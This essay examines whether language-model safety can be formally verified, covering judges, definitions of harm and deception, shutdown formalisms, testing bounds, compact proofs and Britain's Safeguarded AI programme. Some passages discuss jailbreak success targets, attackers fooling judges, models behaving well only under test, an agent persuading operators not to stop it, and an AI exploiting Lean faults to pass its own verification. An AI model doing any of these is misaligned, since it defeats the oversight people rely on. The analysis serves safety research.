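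The set of all texts is also too large because it includes prompts in which the user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. The model's answer is harmful text, but the user has learned nothing from it. A sensible specification would leave out such prompts, but there is no accepted rule for deciding which prompts to exclude.

An attacker who has the weights can change the network as well as the prompt, by training the network further or deleting parts of it. This threat made little sense for image classifiers, since an attacker could train the classifier to be inaccurate. But someone who wants dangerous information from a language model may not care if the model gets worse at everything else. Any proof about the original weights stops applying once the attacker changes them.

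Researchers at first judged whether an attack had succeeded by searching the model's answers for particular phrases. A popular target for automated attacks was an answer that begins "Sure, I can help you with that". This condition can be written as a formula, and a verifier could in principle check it. But a model can begin an answer that way and follow it with nonsense, or give dangerous instructions without any such opening.

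### What a proof about a trained judge would cover

Most researchers now let a second language model decide whether an answer is harmful. Such a judge could also supply the missing ψ. If J is the judge, the specification becomes

for all x in X, J(x, f(x)) = "harmless".

This condition is a proxy specification. It is as precise as an inequality because the judge J is a network with fixed weights. With unlimited computing power, a verifier could treat the model and J as one large network and determine whether the condition holds.

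A proof would establish that the judge accepts every answer the model can give, including any harmful answers that the judge mistakes for harmless ones. Even if the judge wrongly accepted only one harmful answer in a thousand in tests, a verified model could still give a wrongly accepted answer to every prompt, because the error rate was measured on the test set and the model's own answers may be different. If developers train the model until the proof succeeds, the training rewards a harmful answer that fools the judge as much as it rewards a harmless one.

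Rando and colleagues describe several faults in current judges. Many implementations count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even if it is harmless. Attackers can also fool judges, and a defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may score almost perfectly because the two make the same mistakes. People without expertise aren't a reliable alternative, since they often can't tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

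With a judge in hand, there is also a much easier way to get a proof. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose running the judge on every answer before the user sees it:

g(x) = f(x) if J accepts f(x); otherwise, a fixed answer that J accepts.

As long as f always finishes, the combined system g satisfies the specification for every input, whatever f outputs. The proof takes one line and needs no verifier. Its usefulness depends entirely on the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

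Translating written rules into formal logic can change their meaning, and even a sound verifier will then check the wrong property. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), automatic translations into linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, are grammatical more than 90% of the time but have the right meaning in only 44% to 86% of cases, depending on how the translator handles ambiguity. For PDDL, a language for planning problems, 96% of translations are well formed but at most 34% are correct.

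### A formal definition of harm

Perhaps a mathematical definition of harm could replace the judge. Philosophers have struggled to find one, and one of them, Bradley, dismissed the concept as a "Frankensteinian jumble". Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, nevertheless offer a definition. It starts from a causal model, a set of equations that describe how actions and events lead to an outcome o. A function u gives each outcome a value for the person affected, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a number d sets the default, roughly what that person could expect. An action x harms the person if

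- u(o) < d, and
- there is an alternative action x′ such that doing x instead of x′ caused o instead of some better outcome o′.

If the alternative would not have led to anything worse than o, the action also "strictly" harms the person.

The default explains why not every missed benefit is a harm. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. The action and its consequences are the same in both places, and only d differs. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures the amount of harm as

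min(d, u(o′)) − u(o),

or zero if this is negative, using the alternative that gives the largest result. Suppose the value to the waiter equals the tip as a share of the bill, and a customer who could have left 20% leaves 5%. With a default of 0.2 the harm is 0.15, and with a default of 0 there is none.

The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer's model has two actions, doing nothing or hitting the fence. Under that model the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have meant hitting the stationary car and injuring him more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have steered around the obstacle. Adding "alert the driver" as a third action makes the same crash count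 as strict harm. Beckers and colleagues present the definition as a way to locate exactly what the two sides disagree about, and they don't try to settle the dispute.

Specialists also disagree about how to define harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares what happened with the result of a default action instead of a default level of well-being. Beckers and colleagues object that under this definition there is no harm when a doctor follows the standard guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, because the default action is the one the doctor took. *Counterfactual harm* replies that the definition Beckers and colleagues propose counts some events as harms that people wouldn't want to call harmful.

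Beckers and colleagues expect practical causal models to have so few variables that a program can check every possibility, so computing power is not the obstacle. But a chatbot's weights don't contain the causal model that the definition requires. Suppose a user asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. The weights determine the answer, but not who is asking, what that person will do with the number, whether the leaflet in the box gives the same number, or how much worse off the person has to be before it counts as harm. People would have to supply all of this, and some proposals for provable safety call for an explicit model of the world.

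### A formal definition of deception

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception within structural causal games, which are causal models in which some variables are the decisions of agents and others are their payoffs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. A sender deceives a receiver about a statement φ if

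1. the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision,
2. the receiver believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. the sender does not believe φ.

Under the definition, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it chooses a policy for the sake of that outcome. If the outcome were going to happen anyway, some other policy would be at least as good for the agent.

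One of their examples is a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the sender knows which. It can defend or retreat. The receiver sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which pays off only against a weak sender. The sender gets 2 points if the receiver doesn't attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type: defending when strong, retreating when weak. The receiver's best response to a sender that always defends is to attack only if the sender retreats. The sender's payoffs are then:

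| Sender's policy | When strong | When weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend when strong, retreat when weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, if the receiver were certain not to attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Always defending beats honesty by 2.9 to 2.8. Honesty would be better, at 3.0, if the receiver were certain not to attack, so a weak sender defends to prevent the attack, which meets the first condition. The second condition holds because the receiver acts as though the sender were strong, which is false when the sender is weak. The third holds because the sender would defend whatever it observed about its own strength, and so does not count as believing that it is strong.

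Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks these conditions for every combination of chance events in a game. It is sound and complete, like a complete verifier for a small network. They used it to reject deceptive policies during training in two small games, and in both the sender learned the best honest policy.

The program takes as input the game, including its probabilities and payoffs, the sender's policy, the receiver's policy, a reference policy for comparison, and the statement φ. For a chatbot, the weights provide only the sender's policy. They don't show how users will act on each answer. They also don't give the model's payoffs, since training can leave a model pursuing something other than the reward its developers used. Somebody has to decide what honest alternative to use as the reference policy. The program also tests only one statement at a time, while "never deceives"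 covers every statement that an answer could lead someone to believe.

*AI Deception* (2025) uses a broader definition that does not require intention. It counts a signal as deceptive if the signal systematically gives receivers false beliefs that change their actions in the sender's favour. Researchers can test for this effect on people without settling what the model intends, but a specification would still need to describe how people respond. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that such broad definitions can help classify risks but are too coarse to explain why a model gave a false answer. A model may repeat a popular misconception because its training made those words likely, or it may produce the same text because the statement misleads.

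### What a model would do if things were different

A ban on hidden goals concerns what an agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a test for intention that doesn't require knowing the agent's beliefs or payoffs. The test guarantees a certain outcome and checks whether the agent then behaves differently. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting.

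In one test, GPT-4 was instructed to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user said the word but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead, so the test correctly identified "banana" as the goal.

The test gives a stranger result in another case, where GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence named the explosive in plain English and triggered the model's training to refuse. Ward and colleagues prove that their test agrees with the definition based on beliefs and payoffs if the agent makes the best possible choice in every altered situation, but a language model may not do so.

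The test compares several runs, so a specification could in principle include it. With unlimited computing power, a verifier could compare the model's answers to every pair of prompts. But someone would have to decide which pairs differ only in whether the outcome is guaranteed. Adding a sentence to a prompt changes what the user claims without changing whether the outcome is actually guaranteed.

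Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that current language models always have definite beliefs and goals. People usually infer a belief from an action and a desire, or a desire from an action and a belief. This works fairly well with animals, because observers can safely assume that they want food and safety. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and several combinations may predict the same behaviour. Changing the prompt to find out more may give the model new beliefs or lead it to play a role. If there is no fact about which goal a model has, ψ cannot express a property of that goal.

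A more modest specification, which is easier to state, could require that the model behave the same way whether the prompt suggests a test or real use. This is again a comparison between two runs. It would catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, but not one that hides its goal equally well in both situations.

### Accepting correction

"After a stop command from the operator, the system takes no further action" is close to a formula, because a program can recognise the commands and actions it refers to. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of this kind about the actions an AI agent can request through a fixed interface. It excludes truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation because they depend on the meaning of the text. Accepting correction involves both kinds of property, since an agent that stops on command might still talk its operator out of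 giving the command.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) formalises the broader idea as a game in which an assistant proposes an action and a human can approve it or switch the assistant off. Five scores, in strict order of priority, reward the assistant for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi proves that an assistant that maximises the combined score always waits and never sends a false message. If it learns the scores with small errors, its chance of failing is correspondingly small.

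The truthfulness score is precise because the game supplies what a conversation lacks. If S is the true state of the world and O is what the assistant observes, the score is

+1 if the pair (S, O) makes every message true, and −1 otherwise.

The messages come from a small artificial language in which every sentence has a fixed list of situations that make it true. English sentences have no such list, and a verifier examining a chatbot has no access to S. For today's language models, Nayebi suggests measurable substitutes, such as checking answers against retrieved documents. These are proxy specifications and have the same weakness as a trained judge.

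Researchers also disagree about what to require. Nayebi follows criteria from 2015 that say an agent must not try to bring about its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement because it might be good for an agent to encourage a shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. It also requires obedience only in certain circumstances C, since different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. Anyone who uses this specification has to define C. An agent that warns its operators and asks them to switch it off could violate Nayebi's specification but satisfy the 2026 one.

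### Does Rice's theorem rule out verification?

Some writers argue that no verifier could settle these questions even with a perfect specification. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, about yes-or-no questions concerning the function a program computes. Rice proved that if the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no program can answer it correctly for every program.

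Melo and colleagues apply this to AI. Suppose a verifier V can correctly decide, for any program, whether all its outputs are acceptable. Someone can then write a program that runs V on its own code, produces an unacceptable output if V classifies it as safe, and produces only acceptable outputs if V classifies it as unsafe. V is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier can exist.

The undecidability argument correctly rules out a verifier that handles every possible program, but it does not show that any particular program is impossible to verify. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, and in 1949 he proved that his own factorial routine stops.

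A language model with fixed weights and a maximum text length is also much more limited than an arbitrary program, because a verifier could in principle check its finitely many inputs one by one. The self-defeating program can't arise here, because the model would have to run this entire check on itself while producing a single answer. Melo and colleagues themselves describe this "special decidable case" and add that it is intractable.

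They also argue that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which would need an even larger one to check it. But for a network of this kind, time is the constraint, not memory. An exhaustive verifier needs room for the network, its calculations and a counter for the current input, which takes up no more space than one input.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, agrees that questions about any single finite system are decidable but considers this too narrow, because a system that modifies itself could take many forms and a guarantee would have to cover all of them. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no program can settle such questions for all finite systems. This matters for a system that rewrites itself without supervision, but a developer who releases one set of weights needs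 a guarantee only about that set. The next version is also a single finite system, which the developer could in principle check before switching it on.

Rice's theorem doesn't automatically apply to every safety property. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) finds that the theorem cannot in general establish whether traits such as being "contained" or "moral" are undecidable. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a perfect judge, but for honesty and hidden goals, the difficulty lies in writing that judge.

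Undecidability becomes more relevant when a language model works as an agent that can write and run programs, store files and continue without a time limit. Its weights are still finite, but the system as a whole behaves more like an arbitrary program. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) classifies safety in this setting as a claim about every input and every number of steps. Testing can refute such a claim with one bad run but can't establish it, however many runs go well. If an agent can follow only a limited number of paths and someone can list them all, a program can check each one. The remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the deployed system.

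## What can be guaranteed about a large language model instead?

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot will never deceive its users or help them build a weapon. Developers can instead guarantee something weaker about the model, such as a limit on how often it fails, or prove something about another part of the system, such as the program that picks its tokens.

### How low a failure rate can testing show?

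Suppose a model fails with probability p on a randomly chosen prompt. A tester who tries n such prompts independently sees no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 3/n this is

(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05.

If the failure rate were 3/n or higher, about 95% of such tests or more would turn up a failure. After a clean test, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The calculation needs no access to the weights and works for a model of any size. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, it gives these limits:

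| Trials without a failure | Limit on the failure rate | Failures per day within that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The tester also needs a way to recognise failures. If a trained judge marks the answers and misses half of the bad ones, the tester sees failures at a rate of only p/2, so the upper limit on p doubles to 6/n. The judge is a proxy specification, and the developers would have to estimate its miss rate on the same kind of answers.

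The limit applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose 0.1% of the test prompts are medical questions. A test of 100,000 prompts with no failures includes about 100 of them, so it can only limit the failure rate on medical questions to about 3%. If clinics adopt the model and half of all queries become medical, the limit on the overall rate rises to about 1.5%, or 15 million failures a day, even though the model has not changed.

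An attacker deliberately changes the mix of prompts. If one prompt in a million makes the model fail, a test of 100,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but an attacker who finds one such prompt can send it repeatedly. Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, yet its certificates cover every attack within a radius. This is possible because the certifying program adds the noise itself, so the noise's distribution is known exactly, whereas developers don't control what people type.

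If developers retrain a model to fix ten failures and then rerun the same prompts, finding no failures shows little about how the model handles other prompts, so each new version needs to be tested on a fresh sample of prompts.

### Compact proofs

A proof can also establish an average. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to prove statements of the form

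average accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs ≥ b.

One approach is to use mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. Someone who knows how a network gets its answers may be able to prove that the answers are right without trying every input.

They tested this on a toy task. A transformer with one layer and one attention head reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and the networks' accuracy averaged 99.92%.

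The networks use a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower whole number, and it copies whatever it attends to. For the input 5, 12, 60 and 58, it gives 60 about 12 times as much attention as 58, so its output is mostly a copy of 60.

Each proof consists of a program C that calculates b from the weights and a written argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument applies to any network with the same design, but b has to be recalculated for each one. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

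The longest proof runs the network on every input. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To show that the network handles 5, 12, 60, 58 correctly, this proof only has to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and one of the others, such as 60 and 58 with 5s, or 60 and 58 with 12s. Still shorter proofs group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them.

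| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use rougher bounds for two parts of the network | about 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. That gap still matters for safety, because an attacker would look for the inputs the network gets wrong. A bound of 95.3% allows nearly 790,000 such inputs, when the actual number is about 13,000, and it does not identify which ones they are.

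Jason Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. For proofs of the same length, more accurate descriptions of a network tended to come with tighter bounds.

Noise stopped them from going further. The network's attention pattern comes from multiplying several tables of weights, each close to a simple pattern plus small leftovers that follow no visible rule. In practice the leftovers mostly cancel, but a proof that doesn't multiply the tables out has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. For example, 10,000 random errors of plus or minus 0.01 typically add up to about 1, but their worst-case total is 100. In the experiment, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the resulting accuracy bound was worthless.

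The team suspects that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will get worse with every layer. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about what typically happens, but these would not provide a guarantee.

Later work has stayed with small networks that do arithmetic. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams that had explained the same kind of network differently. The paper turned both explanations and a new one into proofs, and the new one gave tighter bounds with less computation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a ReLU layer that earlier work on remainder arithmetic had left unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a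 way to grade explanations of networks, which has been their most successful use so far.

Verifiers can help with such explanations too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses them to find a "circuit", a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a region of inputs. A circuit makes an explanation more trustworthy, but the proof does not show that either the circuit or the whole network behaves well.

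Compact proofs would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to the toy task, because no formula exists for "answer the user helpfully and safely" or for the distribution of a chatbot's inputs. In the toy task, both "output the largest number" and the input distribution have formulas.

### Looking a few tokens ahead

Another weaker claim concerns one prompt and a short stretch of output. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, built a tool called LLMChecker that works as follows:

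1. It runs the model on a fixed prompt and ranks the possible next tokens.
2. It keeps the most probable ones until together they reach a chosen share of the probability, say 80%, or until it has kept a maximum number, say 15.
3. It repeats this for every text that results, up to a set length, and collects all discarded options at each step in a single "other" state.
4. A second program scores each text, for example by counting male and female words.
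5. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in such a tree, finds the chance of reaching a text with a given score.

The tool computed a 33% chance that Gemma-7B, given the opening words of Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, would closely follow the novel for the next five tokens, and a 6% chance for the smaller Gemma-2B. Each calculation took about two minutes. A test of gender bias in Mistral-7B, using the prompt "The player won because", took more than 13 hours because five more tokens produced about 255,000 states.

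These probabilities are exact for the tree, but the tree omits many possible continuations. If the tool keeps 80% of the probability at each of five steps, the tree covers 0.8^5, or about 33%, of what the model might write. The property could still occur in the other 67%, so a result of zero shows only that no continuation in the tree has it. Counting all of the discarded probability as having the property would give a valid upper limit, but that limit would rarely be low enough to be useful.

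The result also applies to only one prompt. When Dennis Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", the chance of male-biased text changed considerably.

### Enforcing the output format

Developers can get a much stronger guarantee by restricting which tokens the system can pick. At each step of constrained generation, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer and sets the probability of all others to zero.

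The pharmacy software's answers must consist of a drug name and a number from 0 to 500. Suppose each digit is one token. After "ibuprofen 5", the program allows any digit or the end of the answer. After "ibuprofen 50", it allows only another 0 or the end. After "ibuprofen 51", it allows only the end, because any further digit would take the number above 500.

The proof takes a few lines. The program never picks a token that rules out a valid ending, so every finished answer is valid. The developer also has to check that the longest valid answer fits within the maximum length, or the system might stop before finishing the answer. The theorem is about the program that picks the tokens, so it holds for every prompt, including an attacker's. It also holds for any weights, so a new version of the model doesn't need a new proof.

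However, the program can force an answer the model would not have given. Suppose the model assigns 90% of its probability to "I don't know", 6% to "200" and 4% to "400". If the format permits only numbers, the user sees "200" 60% of the time and "400" the other 40%. Both answers have the right form, but the user never learns that the model was uncertain. Adding "unknown" to the list of valid answers solves this problem, though the program still can't check whether 200 is the right dose.

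### Proving things about software instead

A language model can also write a conventional program, together with a proof that the program meets a specification. A separate checker then examines the proof. If the proof passes, the guarantee holds even if the model is unreliable or malicious, provided that the checker and the specification are correct.

Verified software has a good record. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, cites a project by the US defence research agency DARPA that put verified components into real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Hired attackers tried for a sustained period to break the components and failed. Such proofs used to take so much human effort that few systems got them, but AI could greatly reduce that effort.

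The specification still needs care. A user might require only that each item in a sorting program's output be at least as large as the one before it, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Together, these two conditions fully define sorting, which is why this kind of software is well suited to formal proof.

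Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposes in the talk *Provably Safe AI* to turn networks into programs that can be proved correct. With Ziming Liu, he trained a recurrent network to add binary numbers. An automated tool examined the network and wrote a Python program that uses the same method. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

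The theorem is about the Python program, so the safe course is to run that program and discard the network. This works if the program does everything the network was needed for. Tegmark expects that most of a large language model's parameters store facts, and that researchers will learn to separate those facts from a much smaller set of algorithms to be verified. Nobody has yet extracted a program that can replace a chatbot. Dafny also cannot check a program for honesty the way it checks one for addition, because honesty has no exact definition.

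### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general scheme called "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

An AI system that schedules power stations could work this way. The world model would contain the equations of the grid and a range of possible demand. The specification might require the chance of an overload to stay below one in a million. The system would submit each schedule with a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple backup controller would take over if the proof failed. Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu has the same structure, and its world model consists of the equations of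 flight and an intruder aircraft that flies straight.

The scheme supplies an explicit account of the outside world, which the weights of a language model lack. Its proofs depend on whether that account is right. If the grid model leaves out heatwaves, a schedule proved safe can still cause a blackout during one.

### The case for provable safety

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that only proof will be enough against a superintelligent adversary. Guardrails may fail to prevent harm, but a system that relies on the laws of physics can make some harms impossible, because no intelligence can break those laws.

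They also argue that people could rely on a proof written by such an AI without understanding it. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a complete proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python. People would need to trust the checker and the specification, but not the AI or its proof. Tegmark wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds, much as they ban drugs whose makers can't state the rate of side effects.

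### The case against

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports formal verification as one method among several but objects to three common arguments for relying on it.

Hatfield-Dodds disputes the argument that researchers can verify the models themselves, because even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing tools. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that proofs which treat the model's rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant to the real system.

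Another is the scheme that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. He thinks it only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent that effort identifying the threats directly. His example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that machines for making DNA should prove their products safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so he estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress.

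The last proposal is to build verified tools instead of general AI. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes such tools but expects companies to keep using machine learning because it will remain better at many tasks. He also doubts that the tools will remain only tools, since anyone can turn one into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asks it what to do next and feeds its answers to a robot.

Andrew Dickson expanded on the point about the physical world in 2024, using the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars as an example. Engineers had formally checked its software for internal faults but had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

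Dickson also argued that a faithful model of most serious threats would have to include human bodies and minds. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Even with the right equations, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. A user who receives a proof about a chatbot also cannot tell whether the company is running the model that the proof describes.

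### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but drew a different conclusion. He said engineers can design their systems to be easy to verify, so they don't need a method that can verify every program. Critics often point out that no such method is possible.

He also thought Dickson was too pessimistic about physics. The known laws cover everything in ordinary experience, and each branch of engineering already has its own formal models and safety rules. He quoted experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems at a doctoral level, which would make verified designs easy to produce.

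When another participant asked whether he meant to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described a narrower goal. He wants to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, with software that has no security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and chips that won't run beyond agreed limits. An untrusted AI could propose designs, and people would use only those whose proofs pass.

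This reply answers part of the criticism. Software and chips have precise descriptions, and Dickson himself favoured verifying code. One could also prove that a DNA machine never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens, since this only requires comparing strings. The machine could still make a pathogen that isn't on the list.

The appeal to physics is weaker because knowing the laws that govern a cell doesn't make it feasible to simulate one. Omohundro's list also included protecting social institutions from manipulation, and nobody has equations for how people respond to persuasion.

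Protecting infrastructure limits the harm that an unsafe AI can do through the protected systems, but it doesn't establish that the AI is safe. A program in a protected system can also have the properties its designers proved and still do damage elsewhere. The designers can prove that it never runs two motors against each other, but to prove that its ordinary messages never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database, they would need a complete description of that database and of everything else on the internet.

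### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas named in this debate is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by ARIA, a British government research funding agency. It has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple founded the programme, which began in 2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and clinical trials. Ammann writes that this demonstration was also supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

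The programme has since moved away from that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the scheme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme redirected the money to tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs.

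ARIA later dropped the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than a general chat service, but companies meanwhile released such models openly, which undercut the purpose of the demonstration. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

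By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to write proofs that would otherwise take too much work. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each finished system. Of the older research projects, ARIA's *Funded projects* lists one on certifying AI agents as active and one on verifying neural networks as closed.

ARIA cancelled work on the original scheme before anyone had completed it, so the change of direction is not evidence that the scheme is impossible. But the programme now concentrates on proofs about code, which both sides of the dispute expect to succeed.

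### What AI-written proofs change

When Dickson and Omohundro made their arguments in 2024, AI was still weak at mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 372 mathematical results found by AI. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate hard optimisation problems. Some of the results have certificates in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. When Aaronson wrote, people had understood almost none of the proofs.

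In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central statement about prime numbers. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean.

These results confirm Omohundro's forecast and Tegmark's claim that a proof can be useful before any person understands it. They greatly weaken the objection that formal proofs take too much expert labour. Vibecheck, the competition verifier that a coding agent largely wrote, is a smaller example of the same change. If a safety property can be stated clearly and has a proof of manageable length, AI may well now be able to find that proof.

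Some properties may have no short proof. A counterexample is short evidence that a network violates a property, but no comparable evidence is known for showing that no counterexample exists, and most complexity theorists believe that none is possible in general. If they are right, then in any proof system, some true statements about ReLU networks have only extremely long proofs, so neither a human nor an AI could write a short one. Aaronson notes that the related question of whether P equals NP is still open.

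A computer could quickly check a proof that uses each of a trillion parameters a few times, even though it would be much longer than the Riemann proof. Length becomes a problem when it grows exponentially with the number of tokens in the prompt, as it does in a proof that goes through all 10^100 possible 20-token prompts.

AI might find structure in a trained network that people have missed and use it to shorten a proof. But the network may have less structure to find than the Riemann hypothesis, which is a short statement about highly structured numbers, because the network may work partly through errors that happen to cancel. AI might help more by designing networks to have short proofs, as certified training does for image classifiers. Those classifiers lost a lot of accuracy, and it is an open question whether better designs could avoid the loss.

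A prover also can't prove a false statement. Even the best certified image classifiers have real adversarial examples, and attackers keep finding prompts that defeat chatbots' safeguards. If a powerful prover were used to check the claim that no prompt produces dangerous help from one of today's models, it would probably return a counterexample, which would be useful to developers but would not guarantee safety.

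Faults in a proof checker also matter more when the proofs come from an untrusted AI. Lean has had faults that allowed people to prove 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such faults. He sees no sign that this has happened, and no AI result with a Lean certificate has had to be retracted. However, an AI has little reason to cheat when proving a mathematical theorem, and it could have a strong one when the proof decides whether it may run its own design. Using a small checker like Tegmark's, or several independent checkers, would reduce the danger.

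Someone still has to choose the statement to prove. Aaronson writes that everyone who cares about "crisply-stated problems" is now in the same position. The Unique Games Conjecture was such a problem, and mathematicians had agreed on its wording long before the proof arrived. They can accept a proof of any length after checking that a short statement in Lean matches what they mean. But in the scheme that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, the statement includes the whole world model, so the part that people have to read could be enormous.

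Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search improves, and her programme funds tools to help people examine them. AI can help by producing odd cases that a specification permits. If a user sees that a sorting program could meet its specification by returning an empty list, they will notice the mistake at once and add the missing condition. A rule against deception is harder to check this way, because people may disagree about whether an example breaks it or may not know enough about the situation to tell.
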